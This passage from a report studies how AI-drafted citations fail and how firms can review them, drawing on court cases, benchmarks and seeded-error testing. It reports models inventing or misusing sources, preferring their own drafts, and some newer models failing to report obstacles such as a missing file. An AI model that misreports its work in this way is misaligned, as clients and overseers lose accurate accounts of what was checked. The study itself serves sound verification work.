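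The system counts a contradiction only if two readers agree on it. Hobbs and Hinson chose this rule because false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker. The rule also means the system catches slightly fewer unsupported claims than its strictest reader does alone. On a public test, the system matched the best published checkers. It worked only from text supplied with each claim, so the test did not measure how well it searches for evidence or ranks sources.

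### Paywalls and sources missing from the list

Software can check a claim against a source only if it can open the source, and Mocan and colleagues found free full text for only 57.6% of the references in their tests. For many American cases, page numbers are available only in the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, so free tools often can't check them.

A genuine source behind a paywall can also look fake. Liu and colleagues tested AI agents on a set of citations, 132 of which were genuine but missing from CourtListener's lookup. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as false, while GPT-5, which searched elsewhere more often, flagged 25%.

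Firms can solve part of this problem by paying for access. Clearbrief, for example, can display sources from LexisNexis if the user has a subscription. But a person's right to read a database may not extend to software. CanLII, Canada's free legal database, did not allow automated agents when Liu and colleagues wrote the blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* When the software can't open a source, it should report "not checked" rather than "supported" or "fake". Someone then has to open the source or remove the citation.

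An approved-source list can also shut out good evidence. New research takes time to reach a list, and some of the best information comes from people. Rolzhausen talked to experts and found that the Islamic State article was too strongly worded. A list of databases would not have led her to them. The exceptions route helps only if it is quick. If approval takes a week, staff will use a worse source that is already on the list, or leave the claim uncited.

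A list also can't stop people from misusing a good source. Terry Carney's article on welfare law would probably have been acceptable under any sensible list, but Deloitte cited it for a recommendation it didn't appear to support.

### Shared blind spots

If the drafting model and the checking model make the same mistakes, an error can get past both. GANDR has this weakness because its Drafter and Critic use the same model. Hiding the Drafter's reasoning from the Critic doesn't remove mistakes that both make because of their training. The evidence is mixed on whether using a checker from another company helps.

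Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. Call this rate FA. It depends on the shares of false claims that each model accepts, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ (the Greek letter rho):

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, that rate rises to about 4.2%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the rate only to about 3.3%.

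Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family and from different families, using one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. With that method, the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, the rate was slightly lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%). Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a firm would do better to choose a checker for its accuracy than just because another company made it.

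Song (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. AI models reviewed 30 pieces of software, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, which may have been the better reviewer.

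Using a different type of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models and ordinary language models made correlated errors when they graded work against a rubric. Grading is a different task from checking citations, but GauntletScore uses the same two types of model.

Lookups avoid much of this problem, because a catalogue has no record of an invented book, however convincing its title. Where only a model can judge whether a passage supports a claim, a firm can also ask it whether the passage supports the opposite claim. If the model accepts both "Sales rose" and "Sales fell" for the same period, at least one answer is wrong. This check won't catch a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

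### When staff trust the green mark

Staff may stop reading once a tool shows a green mark beside a citation. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It is especially risky if the mark means only that the source exists but the reader thinks it means the source supports the claim.

Human checks can make this worse when they cover only the citations that the software flagged. According to Fortune, a GPTZero employee verified every citation that the company's software had flagged in a set of conference papers. That protects authors from false accusations, but it can't find errors that the software passed, such as the false title of Carney's article in Deloitte's report. A firm that sends only flagged citations to a reviewer can miss errors in the same way.

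Software can help reviewers by showing separate results for existence, details, quotation and support instead of one green mark. It can also show the cited passage beside the claim so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it. The firm can also mix some citations that passed the software's checks into the reviewer's list without saying which they are.

Some duties also can't be left to software. The Tenth Circuit's new rule, which takes effect in January 2027, will require a human to verify a filing's authorities, quotations and citations. Software can find the passages and flag likely problems for a lawyer there, but a person still has to read the passages.

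## The view that sign-off means little without proof of review

A court or a firm can require someone to read the sources, but a signature doesn't show whether anyone did. Some people put little trust in a signature, certificate or checking policy unless the firm can show what the reviewer did and that the review would have caught a mistake. They accept that the signer is responsible, but worry that a firm can name a responsible professional, choose the right review tier and buy good software, and still send out a document that nobody has properly checked.

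### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm with more than 900 lawyers, advises OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI, as Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* points out. In April 2026 it represented the liquidators of 30 companies linked to the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. American prosecutors had charged the group's chairman over forced-labour compounds where workers ran online scams. A court in the British Virgin Islands had appointed the liquidators, who wanted a bankruptcy court in Manhattan to recognise the British Virgin Islands case. On 9 April the firm filed an emergency motion for interim powers to protect assets and demand documents.

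Boies Schiller Flexner, the law firm on the other side, found false citations in the motion and told Sullivan & Cromwell. Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads its restructuring group, learned of them on the evening of Thursday 16 April. On Friday he called Boies Schiller to thank them and apologise. On Saturday he wrote to the judge, and his firm filed a corrected motion.

In the letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the emergency motion contained AI "hallucinations". The attached list of corrections has 42 entries across six filings, half of them for the motion, and some entries correct several errors. Many of the errors are wrong page or paragraph numbers. The firm attributed the errors in the motion to both AI and people, without saying which caused each one. It didn't believe that AI had caused any of the errors in the other five filings.

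A few of the errors were more serious. The motion quoted a court as saying that defendants had "obscured the disposition of estate assets", and the correction replaced those words. The motion also claimed that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code expressly allows relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without hearing the other side. Boies Schiller's clients objected that the Code doesn't say this, and the correction later deleted the claim. The whole motion relied on section 1519, so a reviewer could have found the error by opening its most important source.

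The firm had rules against this. Its lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the firm tracks and verifies completion. The training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything", a motto that Above the Law wrongly credits to the firm's Office Manual. The manual says lawyers "must independently check all answers, case citations, and other information" from an AI program. The court had also warned lawyers in a local rule that AI tools "may produce factually or legally inaccurate content", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

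Dietderich took responsibility and wrote that the team had not followed the firm's AI policies, and that the firm's separate citation review had also missed the errors. He didn't say who had reviewed the citations, whether they had opened the cases or how much time they had. Carrier Management notes that he also didn't name the AI program. The firm could prove that its lawyers had finished their training, but there is no similar proof in the letter that anyone had checked the citations.

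Judge Martin Glenn heard the corrected motion on 22 April and granted it the next day. His *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief* doesn't mention the false citations or any penalty for them, but it cites *In re Soundview Elite*, a real case for which the original motion had given the wrong volume, page and year. On 11 June the court also recognised the British Virgin Islands proceedings, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026).

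Above the Law estimated that the mistakes had delayed the liquidators by a couple of weeks. Part of that delay might have happened anyway, because licences they needed to take possession of property arrived only in the week of the hearing. The firm's quick correction probably helped it. Barago's *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (2026) describes another New York case, in which a lawyer ignored an opponent's warning about false citations and then filed more AI-generated material. The judge entered a default judgment against the client.

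A year earlier, Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins told a court that their manual citation check had missed an error made by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The case was *Concord v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by music publishers, and the lawyers had asked Claude to format a reference to a real journal article for a witness's declaration. Claude's version had the right link but the wrong title and authors. A checker who clicked the link would have found a real article and might have stopped there. As at Deloitte, the error came from using AI on the footnotes.

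### Why oversight can be empty

Michael Power, an accounting professor, supplied much of the theory behind this view in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, and when an audit failed, people usually asked for more auditing. Power argued that auditors increasingly examined an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself. Organisations then reshaped themselves to be easy to audit, and the audit could reassure outsiders without showing that the work was any good.

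Sullivan & Cromwell told the judge about its training modules and said it was considering improvements to training and review. Latham said it had added levels of review. Neither law firm's response shows whether the new checks would catch an error that the old ones missed.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing emergency.

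Some legal cases look similar. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* reports that the law firm Gordon Rees voluntarily paid more than $55,000 in legal fees over fake cases and avoided further sanctions, while the judge reprimanded an individual lawyer. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports that Buchalter avoided sanctions after one of its lawyers accepted responsibility and the firm promised more AI education.

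But a lawyer who uses AI and doesn't look up the cases has far more control than a pilot in a failing aircraft. Elish's idea applies better to a reviewer who receives a long document just before the deadline. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covers a case in which a Delaware judge seems to have allowed for this. The judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

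At Sullivan & Cromwell, the senior partner, Dietderich, took the blame. Lat, in *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?*, assumes that an associate did the research and praises Dietderich for not blaming anyone else. That was decent of him, but a senior partner's apology doesn't explain how the check failed.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that gave people a role in overseeing algorithms. He found that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected. The promise of a human check could also make a flawed tool seem acceptable and let officials adopt it without fixing it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people could oversee it, before adopting it.

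His argument is strongest where nobody can look up the right answer, as when an official judges a prediction about a person's future. Deciding whether a source supports a recommendation is more like that problem than checking whether a cited case exists is. A consultancy could apply his remedy by testing whether its reviewers can catch a tool's typical errors before letting staff use the tool in client work.

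### What an approval should depend on

Review is rigorous if its outcome depends on whether the document is right. Performative review produces a record of approval but would have ended the same way if the document had been wrong. The people involved may be sincere. Someone can spend an afternoon carefully reading a brief for style, but if they never open the cited cases, their review of the citations is performative.

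Suppose one draft in ten contains a serious error. The table shows how much a reviewer's approval would tell a client.

| Reviewer | Sound drafts approved | Faulty drafts approved | Share of approved drafts with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves nearly everything | 98% | 98% | 10% |
| Sends back 30% at random | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| Notices some errors | 98% | 60% | 6.4% |
| Notices most errors | 98% | 20% | 2.2% |

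A reviewer who sends back 30% of sound drafts and 30% of faulty ones may have a reputation for being tough, but that reviewer's approval is no better evidence that a draft is sound than approval from someone who signs everything. A firm therefore can't judge its reviewers by how often they reject drafts. It has to know how much more often they reject faulty drafts than sound ones.

American courts already ask for evidence of checking when lawyers want to be paid for it. Barago describes an Oregon case in which the court awarded lawyers just over $8,000 for responding to a brief with AI errors, noting their detailed billing statement. In New York, a judge refused fees to a lawyer whose own papers hadn't mentioned the fake cases and who had no evidence of hours spent on them. Lawyers rarely have to give this much evidence that they checked the briefs they sign.

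### Telling real review from performance

Nobody can directly observe what a review would have found in a different document, but a firm can look for evidence that the reviewer was able to find errors and tried to.

| Question | Evidence of real review | Signs of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reviewer open the sources? | The supporting passage for each claim; database records of when someone opened it | "All citations checked", with no passages; forty citations approved in a minute |
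| Was there enough time? | The reviewer received the draft early enough for its length | A request for approval an hour before the deadline; a review dated after delivery |
| Could the reviewer stop release? | A document that went out late because a reviewer held it back | The project leader can release the work without waiting for an answer |
| What did the reviewer find and change? | A list of faults, with the text before and after | A ticked box; the same comment on every document |
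| How many seeded errors does the reviewer find? | A detection rate for each kind of error | Nobody has measured it |

Most of this evidence can mislead on its own. A database can record that someone opened a judgment, but not that they read it. An honest reviewer has nothing to correct in a sound document, so a review with no changes means little unless it is part of a long run of them. If one draft in ten had a serious error, the chance of 50 in a row without one would be about 0.5%, so a reviewer who approved 50 without finding any would probably have missed something.

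The record should also identify the version the reviewer approved. If someone later gives the footnotes to an AI tool for formatting, the approval no longer covers them. Software can compare the approved file with the one about to be sent and show the reviewer every difference.

Courts differ in how much they ask lawyers to record. A bankruptcy court in Oklahoma requires an attestation form for documents prepared with AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judges Step Up Sanctions on Attorneys Misusing AI*. Greenberg Traurig describes a more demanding New York court rule, under which anyone who signs an AI-assisted filing must state whether they personally reviewed it for accuracy and, if so, describe in detail the steps they took. A lawyer can still lie, but making up a detailed account of a review is harder to do out of habit than signing a form.

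### Planting errors to test the review

Seeded errors are the most direct test, because they show whether the result changes when the document is wrong. Airport security services use the same idea. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. An advisory firm could run its own version in four steps:

1. Someone outside the project copies a draft that is ready for review.
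2. That person plants a known number of errors in the copy, such as an invented case, a wrong page, an altered quotation and a real source that doesn't support the claim. They keep a list that the reviewer can't see.
3. The reviewer checks the copy in the usual time. All reviewers know that the firm sometimes plants errors, but not when.
4. The organiser compares the reviewer's findings with the list, explains what the reviewer missed and deletes the copy. The team then corrects any genuine errors in the original.

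The results can also help a firm estimate how many genuine errors remain. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this method for software in the 1970s. Suppose a reviewer finds 16 of 20 seeded errors (80%) and 12 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as seeded ones, the draft had about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 genuine errors, so about three remain.

That assumption could fail if the organiser planted only invented cases, which are easy to look up. The reviewer might then be finding only 40% of the genuine errors, which would mean the draft had about 30 and still contains 18. Seeded errors should therefore resemble the mistakes that the firm's AI tools make.

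Twenty seeded errors are also too few to rank reviewers. A reviewer who finds 16 could have a true detection rate from about 56% to 94%. Pooling results from several documents gives a better estimate for a team. The firm should also count the sound claims that reviewers flag, because a reviewer who flags everything will find every seeded error but waste other people's time on claims that were sound.

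### A protocol for accounting judgements

A firm can also design the review so that it is harder to complete without thinking. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a way to do this when an accountant uses AI to help with a judgement, such as how much a bank should set aside for bad loans. Their protocol, which dates from November 2026, has four stages:

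1. **Own estimate.** Before seeing the AI's answer, the accountant records a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. The software hides the AI's output until then.
2. **Source-linked AI output.** The AI proposes a conclusion and gives its reasons claim by claim, with a location in the evidence file for each. It also lists missing information, unresolved assumptions and anything that would change its recommendation. The accountant must be able to open every source.
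3. **Structured questions.** The accountant rates agreement with the AI from 1 to 7, then writes down what evidence one of them used and the other didn't, and where their reasoning differs.
4. **Signed record.** The record keeps everything from the earlier stages. The accountant adds a final conclusion, which may differ from the AI's, and signs it.

The accountant must also list every contested or unsupported claim as an exception. Before signing, they must resolve each exception, accept it and give a reason, or withhold the conclusion. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented loan portfolio worth 1,000,000, a 3% probability of default and a 40% loss on loans that default. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of 12,000. The sample record includes that figure, but the conclusion about how much to set aside is withheld, partly because nobody has established that the economic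 forecasts are adequate.

RICS's written reliability decision, by contrast, comes after the surveyor has the AI's output. Recording an estimate before seeing the AI's answer shows how far a person moved towards that answer, but not whether they were right to move. A firm could test this by occasionally giving reviewers an AI answer it knows is wrong and checking whether they adopt it. Recording an estimate is less useful for citations, since there is little point in estimating whether a cited case exists before looking it up.

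The protocol is still a proposal, and Huang and colleagues haven't tested whether it helps accountants reach better judgements. They say that a record does not by itself establish compliance with any auditing standard, or show that the evidence was sufficient or the entries truthful. Their software can check that the steps happened in order and that the required fields are complete, but not whether an explanation makes sense.

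They also expect that the questions could become "ceremonial", and that accountants might cling to a wrong first estimate or reject good advice. They suggest an experiment comparing people working without AI, with AI advice, with advice and the structured questions, and with a further chance to challenge the AI. Everyone would record an estimate first, so the experiment couldn't show whether that first stage helps.

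### Objections

Sullivan & Cromwell's defenders could reply that a breached policy may still be useful. The public learned about one bad motion but wouldn't have heard about any false citations that the firm's training and checks had stopped. If a policy prevented 19 errors out of 20, outsiders would see only the one it missed. A clear policy also sets out what staff should do and gives the firm grounds to act when they don't do it.

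This is a fair point about the firm's policies, but it doesn't show that they work. A firm that has measured its reviewers' detection rate, or fully checked a sample of its finished work, can say how many errors its policies stop. Without such a check, a client has only the firm's word. Above the Law suggests having several people go through every document on paper with a ruler and a red pen. That would probably catch more errors, but people can also do it for show.

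A second objection is that proof of review can become paperwork too. Power's argument counts against his supporters, because every log a firm demands gives it something else to audit. A tired reviewer can type "opened and confirmed" as easily as tick a box. Filling in a log also takes time away from reading sources, and firms may avoid writing down doubts that a client's lawyers could later use against them.

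The best approach is to keep review records short and test a few of them. Someone from outside the project could recheck ten rows of a claim log against the sources and compare the results with the reviewer's. Records also take less effort if reviewers make them while checking claims, since saving the passage that supports a claim produces most of the record.

Seeded errors could end up in real advice. A colleague might copy a paragraph from the test version, or an AI tool might later retrieve the file and use it as a source. The client would then receive a false statement that the firm had planted itself, which is harder to excuse than an error it missed. Test copies therefore need a separate folder that AI tools can't search, a warning on every page once the test is over, and a named person to confirm that they have been deleted. A firm that can't manage this could plant errors in copies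 of old reports instead, although reviewers may work differently if they can tell that no client is waiting.

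## How often AI-drafted claims are wrong, and whether better models change that

If AI models stopped making mistakes, firms could drop most of their checking. As errors became rarer, people who match checking to the stakes would check less, but a court that holds the signer responsible would still want every authority confirmed.

The evidence differs by type of error. The best models of late 2026 have almost stopped inventing some kinds of source, but they still misuse real sources and leave things out.

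### Invented sources

The most encouraging figures come from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, November 2026), a test on Thai law. It gave 33 models the facts of 500 decided court cases, asked for the verdict, the reasoning and the sections of law that applied, and checked whether the sections they cited existed. Without a search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%. The worst model, a small one that anyone can download, invented 53%.

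Statutes are probably an easy case. Legal codes number their sections in order, so a model that guesses a number will often name a real section, whereas a guessed journal article title will almost never match a real one.

Models did much worse on journal references in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked the models to supply it in full, without web search. In 55.4% of responses, the model named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 invented a paper in only 10.2% of its responses, but it declined to answer in 52.1%. When it did answer, it invented the paper about a fifth of the time.

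Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only about half the time. When it got them wrong, it usually had the correct first author and made up the others. The newest model tested dated from May 2026. The test was hard because 50 of the 69 missing references had themselves been fabricated, so a suitable paper may not always have existed. But the task was close to what Deloitte's staff had AI do when completing their draft citations.

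Newer models don't always make fewer citation errors. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues at Princeton published a comparison of eight successive ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. They gave each model the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on court filings in which AI had invented citations, and checked the 8,000 or more case citations the models produced. A citation counted as bad if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The share of bad citations was about 25% for GPT-3.5, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025.

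All eight models were the defaults for free users when they were current, so the results may not apply to the strongest paid models. The results do apply to many people who represent themselves in court, and probably to some lawyers.

The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had been cited more than 500 times. For one GPT-4o version, the median was 105. Obscure cases take longer to check, so the work can grow even if the error rate stays the same. Obscurity alone probably doesn't explain why the error rate rose again, since the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases and had the lowest error rates.

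GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the Thai results suggest that the best models have improved a great deal since. But the two tests aren't directly comparable, because they differ in the country, the kind of source and the price of the models. A firm that changes models should test the new one on the firm's own kind of work before reducing its checks.

A firm should ask what a supplier's accuracy figure was measured against. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) compared the same AI-written legal text with two copies of a national register made ten weeks apart. The measured hallucination rate was 15–21% against the first copy and 0.1–1.1% against the second, which was more complete. Most of the citations that looked invented were missing from the first copy.

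### Real sources used wrongly

Models that rarely invent sources can still often misrepresent real ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models without search tools and examined 5,140 of their citations to legal rules. Of these, 1.6% cited rules that did not exist, while 45.2% cited real rules that did not support the claim.

GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, the highest share of any model, and the worst model got 23.1% right. GPT-5.4 also did the grading, which could have favoured it. However, a legal expert and two students scored a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer, and their scores showed that GPT-5.4 had graded its own answers more harshly than it graded most others. They agreed with GPT-5.4 91% of the time on whether an answer contained a bad citation.

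None of the 15 models is among today's best, so current error rates are probably lower. But readers can't judge an answer's accuracy by its prose, because the researchers found almost no relationship between whether an answer stayed on the subject and whether it was correct.

In the Thai test, current models showed a smaller gap of the same kind. With a search tool, the best ones found 69–88% of the sections the court had relied on, but only 39–61% of the sections they cited were among the court's. An extra section isn't necessarily wrong, since a court doesn't cite everything relevant. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 commercial models the right sections, the models still disagreed with the court's verdict in 8–28% of their answers. Some of those cases may have been debatable, but a failed search couldn't have caused the disagreements.

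A citation can also name the right section but rely on the wrong version of it. In one of the Thai cases, decided in 2014, a woman had died without a husband, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the law did not list siblings as heirs. Parliament added them in 2015. With the current text, a model's answer was that the sister should get the money, but with the 2014 text its answer matched the court's. Both answers cited the same section, so checking the section number would not have caught the error. About half of the 156,650 Thai decisions that the researchers examined cite law that has since changed.

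### Research tools that search before they answer

Suppliers of legal databases once promised that search would prevent hallucinations, and some advertised their AI tools as free of them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools with more than 200 legal questions, using a method they had registered in advance. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something.

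AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. For example, Lexis+ AI applied a legal test for abortion restrictions that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately.

Those percentages are per answer, so they can't be compared directly with the Princeton rates, which are per citation. They are also old. Magesh and colleagues used GPT-4 as their comparison, which is several generations behind today's models. The Thai test is more recent, and all 13 commercial models invented almost no citations when they could search. But it tested general models with a search tool the researchers had built, not the products that law firms buy, so it doesn't show how much those products have improved.

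A search can also fail to find the right source, and a model may then use the closest match. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a passage from a court opinion and several rulings that the cited case might have made. For 1,670 items, he removed the right ruling and added the option "none of these". Six language models still chose a wrong ruling 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of the time. These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better. In client work, this mistake would mean citing a real case on the right subject that doesn't support the point.

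### From one citation to a whole document

Clients receive whole documents, so a small error rate per citation adds up. If each citation has probability p of being bad and errors are independent, a document with n citations has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing at least one bad one. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, that chance is about 74% for a document with 20 citations (1 − 0.9343²⁰). The table also shows the chance for 141 citations, the number in Deloitte's Australian report.

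| Model and type of error | Rate per citation | At least one in 20 citations | At least one in 141 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, invented Thai sections | 0.02% | 0.4% | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, invented Thai sections | 0.2% | 4% | 25% |
| Best GPT-4o version, invented or mismatched US cases | 1.23% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-5.1, invented or mismatched US cases | 6.57% | 74% | Over 99.9% |
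| GPT-5.4, wrong or invented Colombian rules | 9.7% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Errors are rarely independent, however, and a study of investment memos shows how much this matters. Luo and colleagues had four AI systems write 1,440 memos about 30 companies, using only the official documents provided for each quarter. They split the memos into 77,272 claims and used software to compare these with the same documents. The documents contradicted only 1.17–1.77% of each system's claims, but 37–41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

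OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 averaged about 63 claims per memo, of which 1.77% were contradicted. If the errors had been independent, about 68% of its memos would have had at least one. Only 37% did, because the errors clustered. The memos with errors averaged three each, so a reader who finds one can expect to find about two more. Of the 360 Codex memos, 25 had six or more. Assuming independence can therefore overstate how many documents contain an error and understate how many errors the faulty ones contain.

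Most of the errors were wrong numbers. Codex also wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure when it had. One of its memos on Home Depot described comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. Checking the memo's citations would not catch this error, because a statement that a figure was not disclosed has no citation to check.

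People who reviewed 200 of the contradicted claims agreed with the software on 188, so the count is reasonably sound. But it leaves out another 5–11% of claims that the software couldn't settle, and many others that it could confirm only in part. The systems were also given all the right documents, while a consultant's AI tool often has to find its own.

### Weak work and unreported gaps

A document can contain no false claims and still be poor advice. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They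 also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a concern for firms that let a model review its own drafts.

These scores aren't error rates, because a model can lose marks for a dull analysis as well as a false one. But they show how quickly scores can change. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reported Epoch AI's previous round a month earlier, gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 65% each. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model has since gained 17 points and OpenAI's has gained none.

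Newer models can also be worse at reporting what they couldn't do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes two tests in which the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to report an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

This matters in client work because a draft written without a key document can look complete. In the courier example, the consultant's colleague noticed that Schedule 3 was missing from the file. An AI tool that failed to open it might have written that leaving was free without reporting the failure. A drafter can guard against this by having the software log every file it opens and comparing the log with the project folder. Asking the model what it read is less reliable because its answer can leave out a file it failed to open.

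### Why public scandals cannot give a rate

Demir cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that count, because nobody knows how many documents people write with AI or how many of the errors in them go unnoticed. The rate would be one in ten if people had used AI in 22,000 matters, but one in a thousand if they had used it in 2.2 million.

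The cases that become public also aren't typical. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for a point it did not support. In the Colombian test, misrepresented sources outnumbered fabricated ones by 28 to 1. The countries and models differ, but part of the gap probably arises because an invented case is easier to prove than a misused one. A firm that learned about AI errors only from the news would therefore focus too much on invented sources and too little on misused ones.

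### Errors in work written without AI

People misreport sources too. In a 2015 meta-analysis cited by Topaz and colleagues, Jergas and Baethge pooled studies that had compared medical journal articles with the sources they cited. They estimated that about 25% of statements attributed to a source misreported it, and that about 12% did so seriously. At that rate, if errors were independent, an article with 20 such statements would have about a 92% chance of at least one serious error.

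That is no better than GPT-5.4's record on Colombian law, but the comparison is loose because a medical article and a legal answer are different tasks and the graders defined errors differently. There is no comparable figure for consultants' reports.

There is less evidence on mistakes in human-written legal briefs. While testing an AI checker on American appeal briefs filed before 2022, Liu and colleagues came across more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had missed. One brief gave a volume number as 216 instead of 276, and another quoted "jurisdiction over" where the court had written "jurisdiction of". These findings don't give an error rate, because the researchers weren't trying to find every mistake.

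Liu and colleagues call fabricated case citations "exceedingly rare" before generative AI, and invented sources have since spread to fields that previously had little trouble with them. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found three hallucinated references in one conference's 2025 papers and 17 in its 2026 papers. Invented sources also cause readers more trouble than ordinary citation errors. A reader can still find a case by its name when the volume number is wrong, but will search in vain for an invented one.

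Better models, combined with automatic lookups, could eventually remove the need to search for invented sources. Reviewers would still need to check whether real sources support the claims, because people were getting this wrong long before AI. A model that matched claims to sources as accurately as the average author of a medical article would still leave many errors for a reviewer to find.

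## Which errors human reviewers and software find

To catch a bad citation, a reviewer has to open the source and notice that it doesn't match the text. Many studies of human reviewers measure only one of these steps. Software can open every source it has access to, so tests of software mostly measure how well it detects mismatches.

### Whether people open the sources

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. About 25% described comparing the output with other sources. Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious, which misses errors that look ordinary. Some had checked at first but stopped as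 they came to trust the tool.

The respondents were from the general public, and some used AI only for entertainment. Professionals have more reason to check. But people tend to overstate their good habits in surveys, so the figures don't show how many opened a source.

Few researchers have observed people checking AI answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for tasks such as choosing a product or finding medical information. Their main interest was systems that organisations provide, such as customer-service chatbots. They distinguished scepticism (realising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Someone who rejects a wrong answer may have checked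 it or just guessed, so researchers who record only the final decision can't know whether any checking took place.

Of the methods the review covers for getting people to check AI output, general warnings had the weakest effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice. But telling people where a particular AI system tended to fail helped them find its errors in three kinds of task. So if a firm's tool often gets page numbers wrong, the firm would probably do better to tell reviewers that than to put the same disclaimer on every draft.

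Showing sources also tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, but citations can make people more trusting too. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants rated answers with one or five citations as more trustworthy than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants gave lower ratings to answers with random citations than to answers with valid ones. The effect of adding citations was small, since the published statistics imply that the number of citations explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings.

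### Passages, explanations and full documents

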